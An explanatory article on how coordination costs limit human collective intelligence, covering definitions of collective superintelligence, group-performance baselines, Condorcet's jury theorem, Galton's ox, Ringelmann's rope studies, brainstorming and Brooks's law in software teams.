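# Coordination costs and the limits on scaling human collective intelligence

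## What collective intelligence and collective superintelligence mean

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, judged by what the group produces rather than by how able its members are individually. Research teams, juries, companies and scientific fields all have some. One person has limited memory, can attend to roughly one thing at a time and works for a few decades. A long-standing question is whether enough people, connected well enough, could overcome any such limit, or whether the work of connecting them eventually cancels out whatever the extra people contribute. That work is usually called coordination cost, which covers the time and effort a group spends, and the errors it makes, in dividing work, communicating and combining results.

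Hopes for collective intelligence are older than the internet. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), the palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a layer of thought forming around the planet, which he called the noosphere and likened to a "stupendous thinking machine". The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had a more practical goal. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*, Engelbart and Ruilifson (1999) proposed raising the "collective IQ" of organisations, meaning roughly how well they understand events, make decisions and learn. Engelbart wanted groups to get better at improving, so that they would improve faster. In the 1990s, the idea of a "global brain" was applied to the web. Heylighen and Bollen (1996) suggested in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* that web links could strengthen with use, much as associations do in memory.

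Peter Russell and Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation would appear once there were about as many people as there are neurons in the brain, which they put at ten billion. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, called this a coarse analogy and pointed out that the accepted neuron count was nearer a hundred billion. The argument would fail even with a corrected count, because it does not explain how or why the new level would emerge.

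### Definitions

The philosopher Pierre Lévy gave the term "collective intelligence" its modern sense in a 1994 book. According to *What Is Collective Intelligence*, studies that use the term now cover anything from small teams in a room to large groups spread across the internet.

Definitions of collective intelligence differ mostly in how strict they are. Malone and Woolley (2020), in *Collective Intelligence*, require only that individuals act together "in ways that seem intelligent", which includes nearly any functioning group. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, set a much harder test. He required a group to find more or better solutions than its members would find separately, even when their separate solutions are combined. Many useful committees would fail this test. Heylighen thought that most do, and that a group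 of very competent people rarely gets a much better result than they would individually. It seems more useful to treat collective intelligence as a matter of degree, and to argue separately about which comparisons a group should win.

Superintelligence is a much higher bar than collective intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, whether or not it is faster at ordinary ones. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Bostrom also requires that the system's overall performance "across many very general domains" vastly outstrip that of any current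 cognitive system, according to *Collective superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

The phrase "many very general domains" in that condition rules out a group that is superb at only one thing. Firms and universities routinely outperform individuals, but that is not enough to qualify, because "any current cognitive system" includes present-day groups. Bostrom tied the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and allowed that humanity today might look close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene. Whether existing organisations already qualify in some weaker sense is disputed; AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, places corporations nearest to the collective form. The open question is how much more capable human groups could become. In Bostrom's scheme, they can improve by adding intellects or by organising the existing ones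 better.

Adding intellects is a poor substitute for speed on many tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only slightly sooner than one person, by however much the luckiest searcher beats the typical one. A collective also needs work that splits into parallel parts, and it has more communication overhead between those parts. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. One objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, to which *Superintelligence 5* replies that one fast system could take up different approaches at different times. That may be right for a designed system, but it is less convincing for people, since a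 person sped up tenfold would still have had one education and one set of habits.

### What to compare a group with

Judging whether a group did well requires a baseline, and at least four are in use. Suppose four engineers each spend an hour alone checking the drawings of a bridge, and they find 5, 6, 7 and 10 faults. Some faults appear on more than one list, so together they have found 19 different ones. The four then spend an hour working together on a second, equally flawed set of drawings and find 12. Finally, the best engineer spends four hours alone on a third such set and finds 16.

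| Baseline | Faults found | The group's 12 looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen member | 7 on average | a success, by 5 |
| The best member | 10 | a success, by 2 |
| The pooled work of all four, done separately | 19 | a failure, by 7 |
| Equal labour (one person for four hours) | 16 | a failure, by 4 |

The four engineers at their separate desks are a nominal group, meaning a group in name only. A group has a weak group advantage if it beats a randomly chosen member of its nominal group, and a strong group advantage if it beats the best member. These engineers had both when they met, but the meeting was still a poor use of their hour. Process loss is the psychologist Ivan Steiner's term for the gap between what members could jointly achieve and what they do achieve.

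None of the baselines is neutral. Somebody has to merge the pooled lists and remove the duplicates, and the 19 does not include that coordination work. Pooling also needs a rule when the task has a single answer. The experimenter might average the answers, take a vote, or keep the best one, in which case the pooled baseline is the same as the best-member baseline. The experimenter picks the best member using scores that the group did not have, and some of that top score was probably luck.

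Psychologists usually speak of weak and strong "synergy". *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, defines weak synergy as a group outperforming its average member. Over many trials, this is equivalent to outperforming a randomly chosen member, whose expected score is the average of the members' scores.

Whether a group appears to outperform its members can depend on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec (2014) used a well-known exercise in which people imagine being stranded on the Moon and rank 15 items by their importance for survival. A total of 333 students ranked the items alone and then in groups, and the analysis covered 79 groups of about four people. On average, the groups scored 9.80 points above their average member and 0.01 points above their best member. The best members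 averaged 51.01, so the typical group scored about 51 and the typical member about 41. The groups therefore scored almost a quarter higher than their average member, but no better than if each had found its best member and copied that person's answer.

Groups varied widely around this average. The standard deviation on the comparison with the best member was 9.63, so many groups scored well above or well below that person. Instructions may have made some difference. The 21 groups that received no briefing and chose their own way of deciding scored on average 2.47 points below their best member, while the 19 groups that Meslec steered by analogy towards identifying the best answer averaged 3.05 points above. The overall effect of the four conditions on this measure did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08), so this is at most a hint. The design also helped the groups a little,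 because every member had already worked through the list once before the discussion. Against an equal-labour baseline, the groups' results would presumably look worse.

This pattern, in which groups achieve the weak advantage comfortably but struggle to achieve the strong one, seems to be common. The simulation study *Cognitive Distance, Absorptive Capacity and Group Rationality* cites earlier findings that groups are often less rational than their most rational member. AI agents showed the same pattern in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), where teams attempted three exercises from human group psychology, including the Moon task. The teams matched or beat the average of their members on all three but fell short of the best individual, even though matching that individual would have counted as a pass.

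Heylighen considers a group collectively intelligent if its members do better together than they would have done apart. *Collective Thinking* describes a 2026 experiment in which about thirty anonymous people edited a shared document for an hour, with no leader and no assigned tasks. They wrote a story in one session and a discussion paper in another. The paper went more smoothly because people could work on its sections separately, so crowds may be better suited to tasks that can be divided this way. But Heylighen reported no comparison with people writing alone, and without that baseline the experiment cannot show that the group was collectively intelligent in this sense.

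### Three questions about size

A larger group can be smarter in the sense that it has more total output, more output per person, or the ability to do something that no member could do at all. A group can improve in one of these senses without improving in the others. Ten translators working on ten separate books translate ten times as many pages as one translator, but output per person stays the same and nobody can do anything new. As a research group grows, each person might produce less, yet the group might reach a result that no member could have reached alone.

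Heylighen's paper on the web helps to explain where new abilities come from. If every member of a group understood a problem in the same way, they would all find the same solutions in the same way, and dividing the work would only make the group faster. Novel solutions need people who see the problem differently. These people have to explain how they see the problem as well as their answers, which takes far more communication and a good deal of spare attention from listeners. The differences that help a group find new solutions are therefore also a source of its coordination cost, which makes it hard to keep the differences while eliminating the cost.

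*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between quantitative and qualitative gains. In a quantitative gain, the group solves a problem much as an individual would, but with more resources. For example, averaging estimates from n individuals whose errors are independent and have equal variance divides the error variance by n. In a qualitative gain, the group works in a way that no individual can. Animals spread over an area sample it at many points at once, and can infer what lies in places that none of them has visited. A group's memory can also outlast every member. Pilgrim and colleagues weigh these gains against the costs of synchronising, of splitting and recombining tasks, and of communication, which can grow rapidly with group size. They also note that some tasks can hardly be split, such as cracking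 a nut with a stone, where a second chimpanzee cannot usefully help the first.

Heylighen measures intelligence by the problems solved in a given interval, so by his measure enough labour amounts to an ability. No individual can put in ten thousand working years, so any project that needs them is beyond every individual, even if each step is routine. Nobody seriously disputes that large groups do things that no member could do in this sense. A harder question is whether a group can solve a problem that no member could solve however long they had. That ability would be much closer to what Bostrom means by quality superintelligence, and evidence about big projects does not establish whether groups have it.

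For total output and output per person there is a convenient piece of notation. Researchers often fit the formula

output = a·n^b

where n is the number of people, a is the output of one person working alone, and b is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log(output) = log(a) + b·log(n), so b is the slope of the line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Output per person is a·n^(b−1). If b is exactly 1, output grows in proportion to the group. If b is above 1, scaling is superlinear and each person produces more in a larger group. If b is below 1, scaling is sublinear and each person produces less, although the total still rises as long as b is above 0.

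With an exponent of 0.8, a group ten times as large produces about 6.3 times as much, so output per person falls to 63 per cent of what it was. To produce ten times as much, the group needs about 18 times the people. At an exponent of 0.5, it needs a hundred times the people, and a thousandfold gain would take a million times as many. At an exponent of 1.2, ten times the people would produce nearly 16 times as much.

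Even when scaling is sublinear, the formula grows without bound as n increases, as long as b is above 0. The practical limit is the number of people available. At an exponent of 0.5, all eight billion humans working together would produce about 90,000 times as much as one person.

That last figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates the curve far beyond any group whose output has been measured. The formula also cannot describe a group whose output peaks and then falls as more people join, or one whose output levels off at a maximum. And it needs a measure of output on which "twice as much" is meaningful. The number of faults found or papers published works, at least roughly, but a score on the Moon exercise does not, because it has a maximum and a group already near it can barely improve its score however many people it adds.

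## Early theory and measurement of group performance, 1785 to 1987

Research on group performance began as two largely separate traditions. Voting theorists and statisticians studied people who judged something separately, and found that pooling their judgements improved accuracy. Engineers and psychologists studied people doing a job together, and found that each person did less than they would have done alone. These findings are compatible because voters can work as a nominal group, in which nobody has to wait for anyone else, while people pulling on the same rope cannot.

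### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how likely a majority vote is to be right. His theorem, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

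Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is slightly better than one voter. For any odd number n, the same calculation gives

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2,

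where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right.

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

When two voters join a group with an odd number of members, they can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority p/(1−p) times as often as they overturn a right one, a factor of 1.5 when p is 0.6. Adding voters therefore helps when p is above one half. When p is below one half, the factor is below 1 and each added pair does more harm than good, which is why the bottom row of the table gets worse with size. A large enough group of people who are each wrong more often than right will almost always reach the wrong verdict.

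People who are usually sensible can still be less likely than not to be right on particular questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Adding jurors would then make a wrong verdict more likely, and the jurors couldn't tell from the size of the majority that the verdict was wrong.

When voters are only slightly better than chance, a group needs a great many of them to decide reliably. It takes about 10,000 voters with an accuracy of 0.51 to match 101 voters with an accuracy of 0.6, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the margin over one half. A small improvement in each voter's accuracy can therefore help the group far more than adding voters.

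The assumption that everyone is equally competent also matters. A single expert who is right 90 per cent of the time does better alone than in a committee with two people who are right 60 per cent of the time, whose majority is right only about 79 per cent of the time. Independence is even harder to defend, because voters who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes, and extra votes then add less than the formula implies. The theorem also leaves out coordination costs. Going from 11 voters to 101 raises the calculated accuracy from 0.75 to 0.98, but a real organisation would have to pay for ninety more people's time.

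### Galton's ox

The best-known early measurement of pooled judgement came from a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to write on a card what they thought a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi*, the statistician Galton (1907) analysed 787 of the cards, after discarding thirteen that were defective or illegible. He thought the middle guess was the fairest measure of the crowd's opinion, because a majority would have voted down any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8 per cent.

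Galton's figures for the median guess and the ox's weight were both slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, a difference of 11 pounds. The mean, which Galton calculated only after a reader wrote to ask for it, was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

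Most individuals did much worse. A quarter of the guesses were at or below 1,162 pounds and another quarter at or above 1,236, so about half the competitors missed by 35 pounds or more. By the standards set out earlier, the crowd easily had a weak group advantage but not a strong one. Galton's worksheets show that one competitor guessed exactly 1,197, which tied the mean, and his table of percentiles implies that roughly one competitor in ten came closer than the median did. Nobody could have picked out those people beforehand.

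The exact hit involved some luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the average of 787 independent and unbiased guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or about two pounds. The guesses also had no large shared bias, possibly because many of the competitors knew cattle. Galton had compared the average competitor to the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who estimated the meat on live animals as part of their work. Perry-Coste seems to have had the stronger argument. A crowd with no experience of cattle might have shared a bias, which averaging would not have removed.

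Galton's competitors also did not have to work together. He remarked that oratory had not influenced their judgements. The only coordination was his labour in sorting the cards, which would have grown roughly in proportion to the number of cards.

### Ringelmann's rope

The evidence for losses is older than Galton's ox study, although it reached psychologists later. Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, gathered his data in the 1880s and published them in 1913. He mainly wanted to know how workers could best push or pull a load, and comparing individuals with groups was a side issue. For decades, psychologists knew his work only from a short German summary published in 1927, and some thought he was a German psychologist. In *Ringelmann rediscovered*, Kravitz and Martin (1986) tracked down the original article.

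People pulling alone averaged 63 kilograms of force. The following table uses the group figures in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979). The pull for two people is calculated from the percentage.

| People pulling | Sum of solo pulls | Actual pull | Actual as a share of the sum | Shortfall | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 kg | 63 kg | 100% | 0 kg | 0 |
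| 2 | 126 kg | 117 kg | 93% | 9 kg | 1 |
| 3 | 189 kg | 160 kg | 85% | 29 kg | 3 |
| 8 | 504 kg | 248 kg | 49% | 256 kg | 28 |

Eight people pulled harder than three, but the five extra people added only 88 kilograms in total. The scaling exponent was about 0.85 from one person to three and about 0.45 from three to eight, so no single exponent describes the whole range.

Steiner offered a neat account of these numbers. In 1972 he put his idea of process loss in a formula:

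actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Potential productivity is what members could achieve with perfect organisation and full effort, given their abilities and the demands of the task. In rope pulling, it is the sum of the solo pulls. Steiner pointed out that Ringelmann's shortfall rises in proportion to the number of pairs in the group, which is n(n−1)/2 for n people. In the table, the shortfall is about nine kilograms per pair. That looks like a coordination problem, in which each person has to match the timing and direction of everyone else's pull.

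If the pattern continued, total pull would peak at seven or eight people, and a team of fifteen would produce no force at all. Since teams of fifteen can obviously pull a rope, the rule must break down somewhere. It also rests on three group sizes from one set of workers. And a rising shortfall does not by itself show that people were getting in each other's way, because they might simply have been trying less hard. Ringelmann himself put the losses down to coordination, though according to Kravitz and Martin he knew that motivation could play a part. (The effect still attracts curve-fitters: Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply one formula to classical human groups and teams of AI agents.)

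### Separating lost effort from lost coordination

To find out which explanation was right, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first had to reproduce the effect. They built a wooden frame with footrests to stop people slipping and a crank that kept the rope taut, so that nobody wasted effort holding it up. They then tested 102 male students in 17 groups of six. People pulled at 91 per cent of their solo strength in pairs, 82 per cent in threes and 78 per cent in sixes. The decline beyond three people was not statistically significant. They did not find the steady decline that Ringelmann had reported, possibly because their better apparatus removed some of the mechanical losses.

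In the second study, each of 36 students pulled alone but was sometimes led to believe he had partners. He took the front position on the rope and wore a blindfold, supposedly so that the experimenters could study the effect of having no visual feedback. Up to five confederates stood behind him, swaying the rope an inch or two and making occasional sounds of exertion, without pulling. No student became suspicious. Because only the student was pulling, poor coordination could not reduce his score, yet his pull fell to about 90 per cent of its solo level when he believed he had one partner, 85 per cent for two and 86 per cent for five.

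Latane and colleagues concluded from this that reduced effort explained virtually all of the loss. That is about right for groups of three, where the real groups lost 18 percentage points and the pretend groups lost 15. In groups of six, the real groups lost 22 points and the pretend groups lost 14, which leaves more than a third of the loss to coordination. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different students and slightly different equipment.

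The design also had a flaw, which Levinger himself had raised. Students who were not pulling stood and watched, so a student pulling alone had the largest audience. Being watched may have made him try harder, which would make his effort in a group seem low by comparison.

Latane and colleagues fixed this by having people shout instead of pull ropes. Six people at a time wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of shouting, so they could not see or hear each other. On some trials a person shouted alone while believing that one or five others were shouting too. The audience stayed the same size throughout. People shouted at 82 per cent of their solo intensity when they believed they had one partner, and at 74 per cent when they believed they had five. In real groups, output per person was 66 per cent of the solo level in pairs and 36 per cent in groups of six.

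They used the term "social loafing" for the drop in individual effort that comes from being in a group. They attributed half of the loss in shouting to loafing and half to poor coordination, although in groups of six loafing accounts for only 26 of the 64 percentage points lost. The coordination loss is also specific to shouting, since it includes sound waves cancelling each other out and people facing different ways, which have no obvious equivalent in a design office. The finding about effort seems more likely to carry over to other work.

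Latane and colleagues suggested several reasons why people loafed even when told to shout as loudly as they could, including a suspicion that the others were slacking. Their most general argument was that if a group of n people shares its reward equally and nobody can measure individual contributions, each member has little incentive to work harder, because they get back only 1/n of what their extra effort earns. Making each contribution identifiable should therefore restore the incentive. *Making better decisions in groups*, a later review, also attributes loafing to the belief that one's contribution cannot be identified, and to the belief that it is dispensable.

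For the pretend groups, effort per person fell roughly as n^(−0.14), so loafing alone would leave total effort growing as n^0.86. This penalty is moderate and not inevitable. Latane and colleagues contrasted Soviet collective farms, where private plots on under one per cent of the land produced 21 per cent of the value of farm output, with Israeli kibbutzim, whose cows gave more milk than the rest of the country's herds. The farms differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence about effort, but the kibbutzim suggest that sharing the proceeds need not ruin productivity.

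Results from rope-pulling and shouting experiments may also not apply to groups in general. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, noted that the classic loafing studies avoided tasks with specialised parts, as well as realistic communication and leadership. A group could hardly do better than the sum of its members when they had no labour to divide and nothing to learn from each other.

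### Steiner's task types

Steiner's formula is more useful if potential productivity can vary with the task. Rope pulling is an additive task, in which the group's output is the sum of its members' outputs. In a disjunctive task, the group does as well as its best member, as when only one person needs to solve a puzzle. In a conjunctive task, the group does only as well as its weakest member, as when climbers roped together must move at the pace of the slowest.

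Group size affects potential performance very differently in these three kinds of task. Suppose ability at some job is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population, and a group of n people is drawn at random. The group's potential is then, on average, 50n for an additive task, 100n/(n+1) for a best-member task and 100/(n+1) for a weakest-member task.

| Group size | Additive | Best member | Weakest member |
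|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 450 | 90 | 10 |
| 19 | 950 | 95 | 5 |

The table does not yet include process loss. On a weakest-member task, a bigger group does worse even if everybody cooperates perfectly, because it is more likely to contain someone very slow. People may partly make up for this by trying harder. *The Role of Sex in Individual and Group Rowing Performance* describes the Köhler effect, in which members, especially weaker ones, increase their effort when they feel that the group cannot do without them. This is roughly the opposite of loafing, and it fits the idea that people slack when they think their contribution is dispensable.

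On a best-member task, each added member helps less than the last. If coordinating with each added member lowered the group's score by one point, the ideal size in this example would be nine, because a tenth person would add slightly less than one point. On an additive task, the same loss would hardly matter, since every new member adds 50 points. A coordination cost that is trivial for one kind of work can therefore determine the best team size for another.

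The best-member figures also apply only if the group recognises and adopts its best answer. The Moon exercise described earlier suggests that groups often do not.

In Steiner's formula, process can only subtract from a group's potential. The formula therefore cannot account for discussion that gives people ideas they would not otherwise have had, as brainstorming was supposed to do.

### Brainstorming and production blocking

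The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming, in which group members produce as many ideas as they can and withhold criticism. At Yale in 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block compared brainstorming groups with nominal groups, in which people work alone and their ideas are pooled. The nominal groups produced about twice as many ideas. Later work found the same pattern, and *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* reports that brainstorming groups also produce fewer good ideas.

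Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why brainstorming groups lose productivity. The first tested whether people loaf in groups because nobody keeps track of who contributed what. They told some participants that they would be assessed personally and others that they would be assessed collectively. Personal assessment raised output, but whether people worked alone or in a group still made a large difference, so loafing could not be the main cause.

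People might also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In the second experiment, making participants anxious about evaluation reduced the number of ideas they had, even when they brainstormed alone. If that fear explained the group deficit, raising it should have affected people in groups and people working alone differently, but the third experiment found no such interaction.

That left production blocking, the loss that occurs because only one member can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe manipulated it directly in their fourth experiment and found that it accounted for most of the shortfall.

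In a 20-minute session, four people working separately have 80 minutes between them to state ideas. If they take turns speaking around a table, they have only 20, and forty people would have no more. If speaking time were the only limit, a group's total output would not grow with its size, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of zero. Real sessions are less constrained, because people run out of ideas and leave gaps for others to fill. Still, blocking, unlike loafing, can seriously reduce output even when every member is doing their best.

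Besides taking up time, waiting to voice an idea may interfere with thinking of the next one, as Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation*. They examined this in three experiments by imposing delays on individuals at computer terminals, which separated the effect of waiting from other group effects.

If taking turns is the problem, people could write their ideas down separately and share them afterwards. Such remedies help, but Stroebe and Diehl, in a later review, found that even the most successful ones only brought group members up to the level they would have reached working individually. They suggested that group brainstorming remains popular partly because of an "illusion of group effectivity", the belief among group members that discussion makes them more productive.

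## Brooks's law and the dispute over team size in software, 1975 to 2024

Writing a large program can take years, whereas pulling a rope or listing ideas takes minutes, and the parts that different people write have to work together. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book of essays on software projects. It contains the rule now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks warned when he introduced the rule that he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

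The title of *The Mythical Man-Month* refers to a unit that managers used for planning, the work of one person for one month. A project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but Brooks argued that its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a task without communicating, as they can when picking cotton. On a software project, newcomers need training, colleagues have to coordinate, and some steps have to happen in order.

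### Training newcomers

Each new worker has to learn the technology, the goals of the project and the plan of work. Nobody can do part of this learning for them, so the total effort of training rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. On a late project, the only people who can teach them are already struggling to finish.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They take two months to reach the first milestone. If only that first part was underestimated, 9 person-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete 2 person-months of work. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do the remaining 7 person-months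 of work.

The team will miss its deadline, but if training were the only delay the extra people caused, adding them would make the team finish sooner. The original three would have needed three more months, finishing at the end of month five. Five trained people can do 7 person-months of work in 1.4 months, so they would finish before the middle of month five.

Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined, because the team would also have to divide the work into five parts instead of three, wasting some of what it had already done, and spend longer on system testing. He did not estimate the size of either effect. The two effects together would have to add 3 person-months, a quarter of the original estimate for the whole job, to cancel the gain from the added people. That is plausible, but his example does not establish it.

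The same arithmetic shows that timing matters. Suppose the original three had only one month of work left when the newcomers arrived. The newcomers would spend that month in training, their teacher would get nothing else done, and the project would finish about six days later than it would without them. With these numbers, adding two people shortens the project only if the original team has more than a month and a half of work left. Brooks's law is therefore most reliable near the end of a project, when managers are also most likely to notice that they are late.

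Brooks left a second case as an exercise for the reader. In it, the whole job was underestimated by half, so 18 person-months remain after two months and the manager needs six more people to meet the deadline. If all three original members stop work for a month to teach them, the team of nine could finish at the end of month five. The original three alone would finish at the end of month eight. To finish no sooner than that, the larger team would have to lose 60 per cent of its time after training to coordination and rework. Brooks had no doubt that the larger team would finish later than the original three, but training cannot be the main reason.

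### Pairwise communication

Brooks thought communication was a worse problem than training. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people needs n(n−1)/2 channels, one for each pair, so ten people need 45 and fifty need 1,225. Meetings of three or more people add to the burden. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, briefly summarizes the argument by stating that the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating and merging it grows with the square of that number.

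A simple model, which is not Brooks's own, shows what this would imply. Suppose each channel takes up a fraction c of the working time of both people in the pair. Each person has n−1 channels and so has 1 − c(n−1) of their time left for the work itself. The team's output, measured in the work of one undistracted person, is

output = n(1 − c(n−1)).

The following table uses c = 0.02, or 48 minutes of a 40-hour week for each colleague.

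| People | Time each has left for work | Team output | Effect of adding one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 | +0.6 |
| 20 | 62% | 12.4 | +0.2 |
| 25 | 52% | 13.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 22% | 8.8 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 2% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

If each communication channel takes 2% of a person's time, output peaks with 25 or 26 people, who together produce as much as 13 people working alone and spend about half their time coordinating. Fifty people produce only as much as one person working alone. In general, output peaks at n = (1+c)/(2c), where n is the number of people and c is the share of a person's time that each channel takes. Halving c roughly doubles both the best team size and the maximum output, so better communication tools would raise the limit but not remove it.

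A manager could easily overshoot the peak, because a new hire can look worthwhile when judged only on their own output. The twenty-first person in this team spends 60 per cent of their time on useful work, but they also take 2 per cent of the time of each of the other twenty, or 40 per cent of one person's time in total. The team therefore gains only 0.2 of a person's full-time work.

Steiner's account implies the same curve for Ringelmann's rope pullers, with c at about 0.07. The model assumes that members are equally able, that they can divide the work perfectly, and that talking to a colleague takes time but never improves the work. It also assumes that each channel takes as much time in a large team as in a small one. The least realistic assumption is that every pair needs a channel. With c = 0.02, a team of 51 would produce nothing, yet much larger groups release software, so not every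 pair of their members can be spending that much time coordinating. Reporting trees, for example, need far fewer channels.

### Steps that nobody can divide

Some work takes the same time however many people are available. Brooks compared it to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned. He thought many software tasks were like this because of debugging, where a programmer often has to fix one error before the next becomes visible.

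Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for machines with several processors, gives the resulting limit. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers can split the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1−s)/n).

When s is 5 per cent, 20 people finish about 10 times as fast as one, and 100 people about 17 times as fast. No number of people can finish more than 20 times as fast, because adding people doesn't shorten the sequential 5 per cent.

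Brooks's scheduling rule suggests a much lower limit. He allotted a third of the calendar to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter to testing the complete system. If everything except that last quarter could be divided among unlimited staff, the planned project would still go at most four times as fast. Coding is perhaps the easiest part to divide among more people, but even instant coding would save only a sixth of the schedule.

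Under Amdahl's law alone, adding people to a team eventually stops helping but never slows the work. Extra people slow it only if they also need training or take up their colleagues' time.

### The surgical team

Brooks's remedy was to have very few people do the central work. He adopted a proposal by Harlan Mills, another IBM software engineer, to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person "does the cutting" and everyone else supports them. According to *The surgical team* (2018), a summary of Brooks's chapter, the team should have at most ten people. The surgeon specifies, designs, writes and tests the program. A co-pilot can do the same work but has less experience, an administrator handles the bureaucracy, and an editor works on the documentation.

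University course notes on the same chapter, *The Surgical Team*, describe several other support roles. Two secretaries handle correspondence and filing, a program clerk files the code, and a toolsmith maintains the team's computing systems and writes utilities. Version control software, which records every change to a program, has since taken over the clerk's job.

Ten equal programmers would have 45 channels between them, compared with nine if nine assistants each dealt only with the surgeon. The argument also depends on differences in ability. The 2018 summary suggests that one programmer may be ten times as productive as another who earns half as much. If so, nine of the weaker programmers would produce less than one surgeon even if coordination took no time, and they might be more useful saving the surgeon's time.

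This reduces coordination costs by leaving the central work to the surgeon. The team can produce more than the surgeon could alone, but it cannot design anything too large for the surgeon to understand. A bigger system needs several surgeons, who must coordinate with each other.

### Open-source software as a test

Open-source projects seemed to contradict Brooks's law. Anyone can read the code and propose changes, and some projects have attracted thousands of contributors. Eric Raymond, a programmer and early advocate of open source, summed up the advantage as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system.

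Raymond argued that Brooks had implicitly assumed that everybody talks to everybody else. In open source, most people work on separate pieces and send their changes to a small core group, so only the core group carries the full communication load. This is a good objection to the pairwise model but a weaker one to Brooks's general point, because the core group still has to review everyone else's changes, and its time is limited.

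Schweik and English (2007), in *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*, tested the two laws on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source projects. They classified 107,747 projects as successful, abandoned or indeterminate, mainly by whether the developers kept releasing new versions and whether people downloaded them. Projects with more developers were more likely to succeed, which they took as support for Linus's law. But promising projects also attract developers, so success may have led to larger teams. A higher chance of success also doesn't mean that each developer got more done.

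### Superlinear or sublinear?

Later researchers measured output more directly, using the public record of every change to a project's code. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, they counted the commits, which are saved batches of changes, and the developers who had made at least one. They estimated a scaling exponent over periods of 250 days.

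The average exponent was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache Web Server, the exponent was 1.5. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) counts 104 of the 164 projects as having superlinear output. Sornette and colleagues got similar results with time windows of one to ten days.

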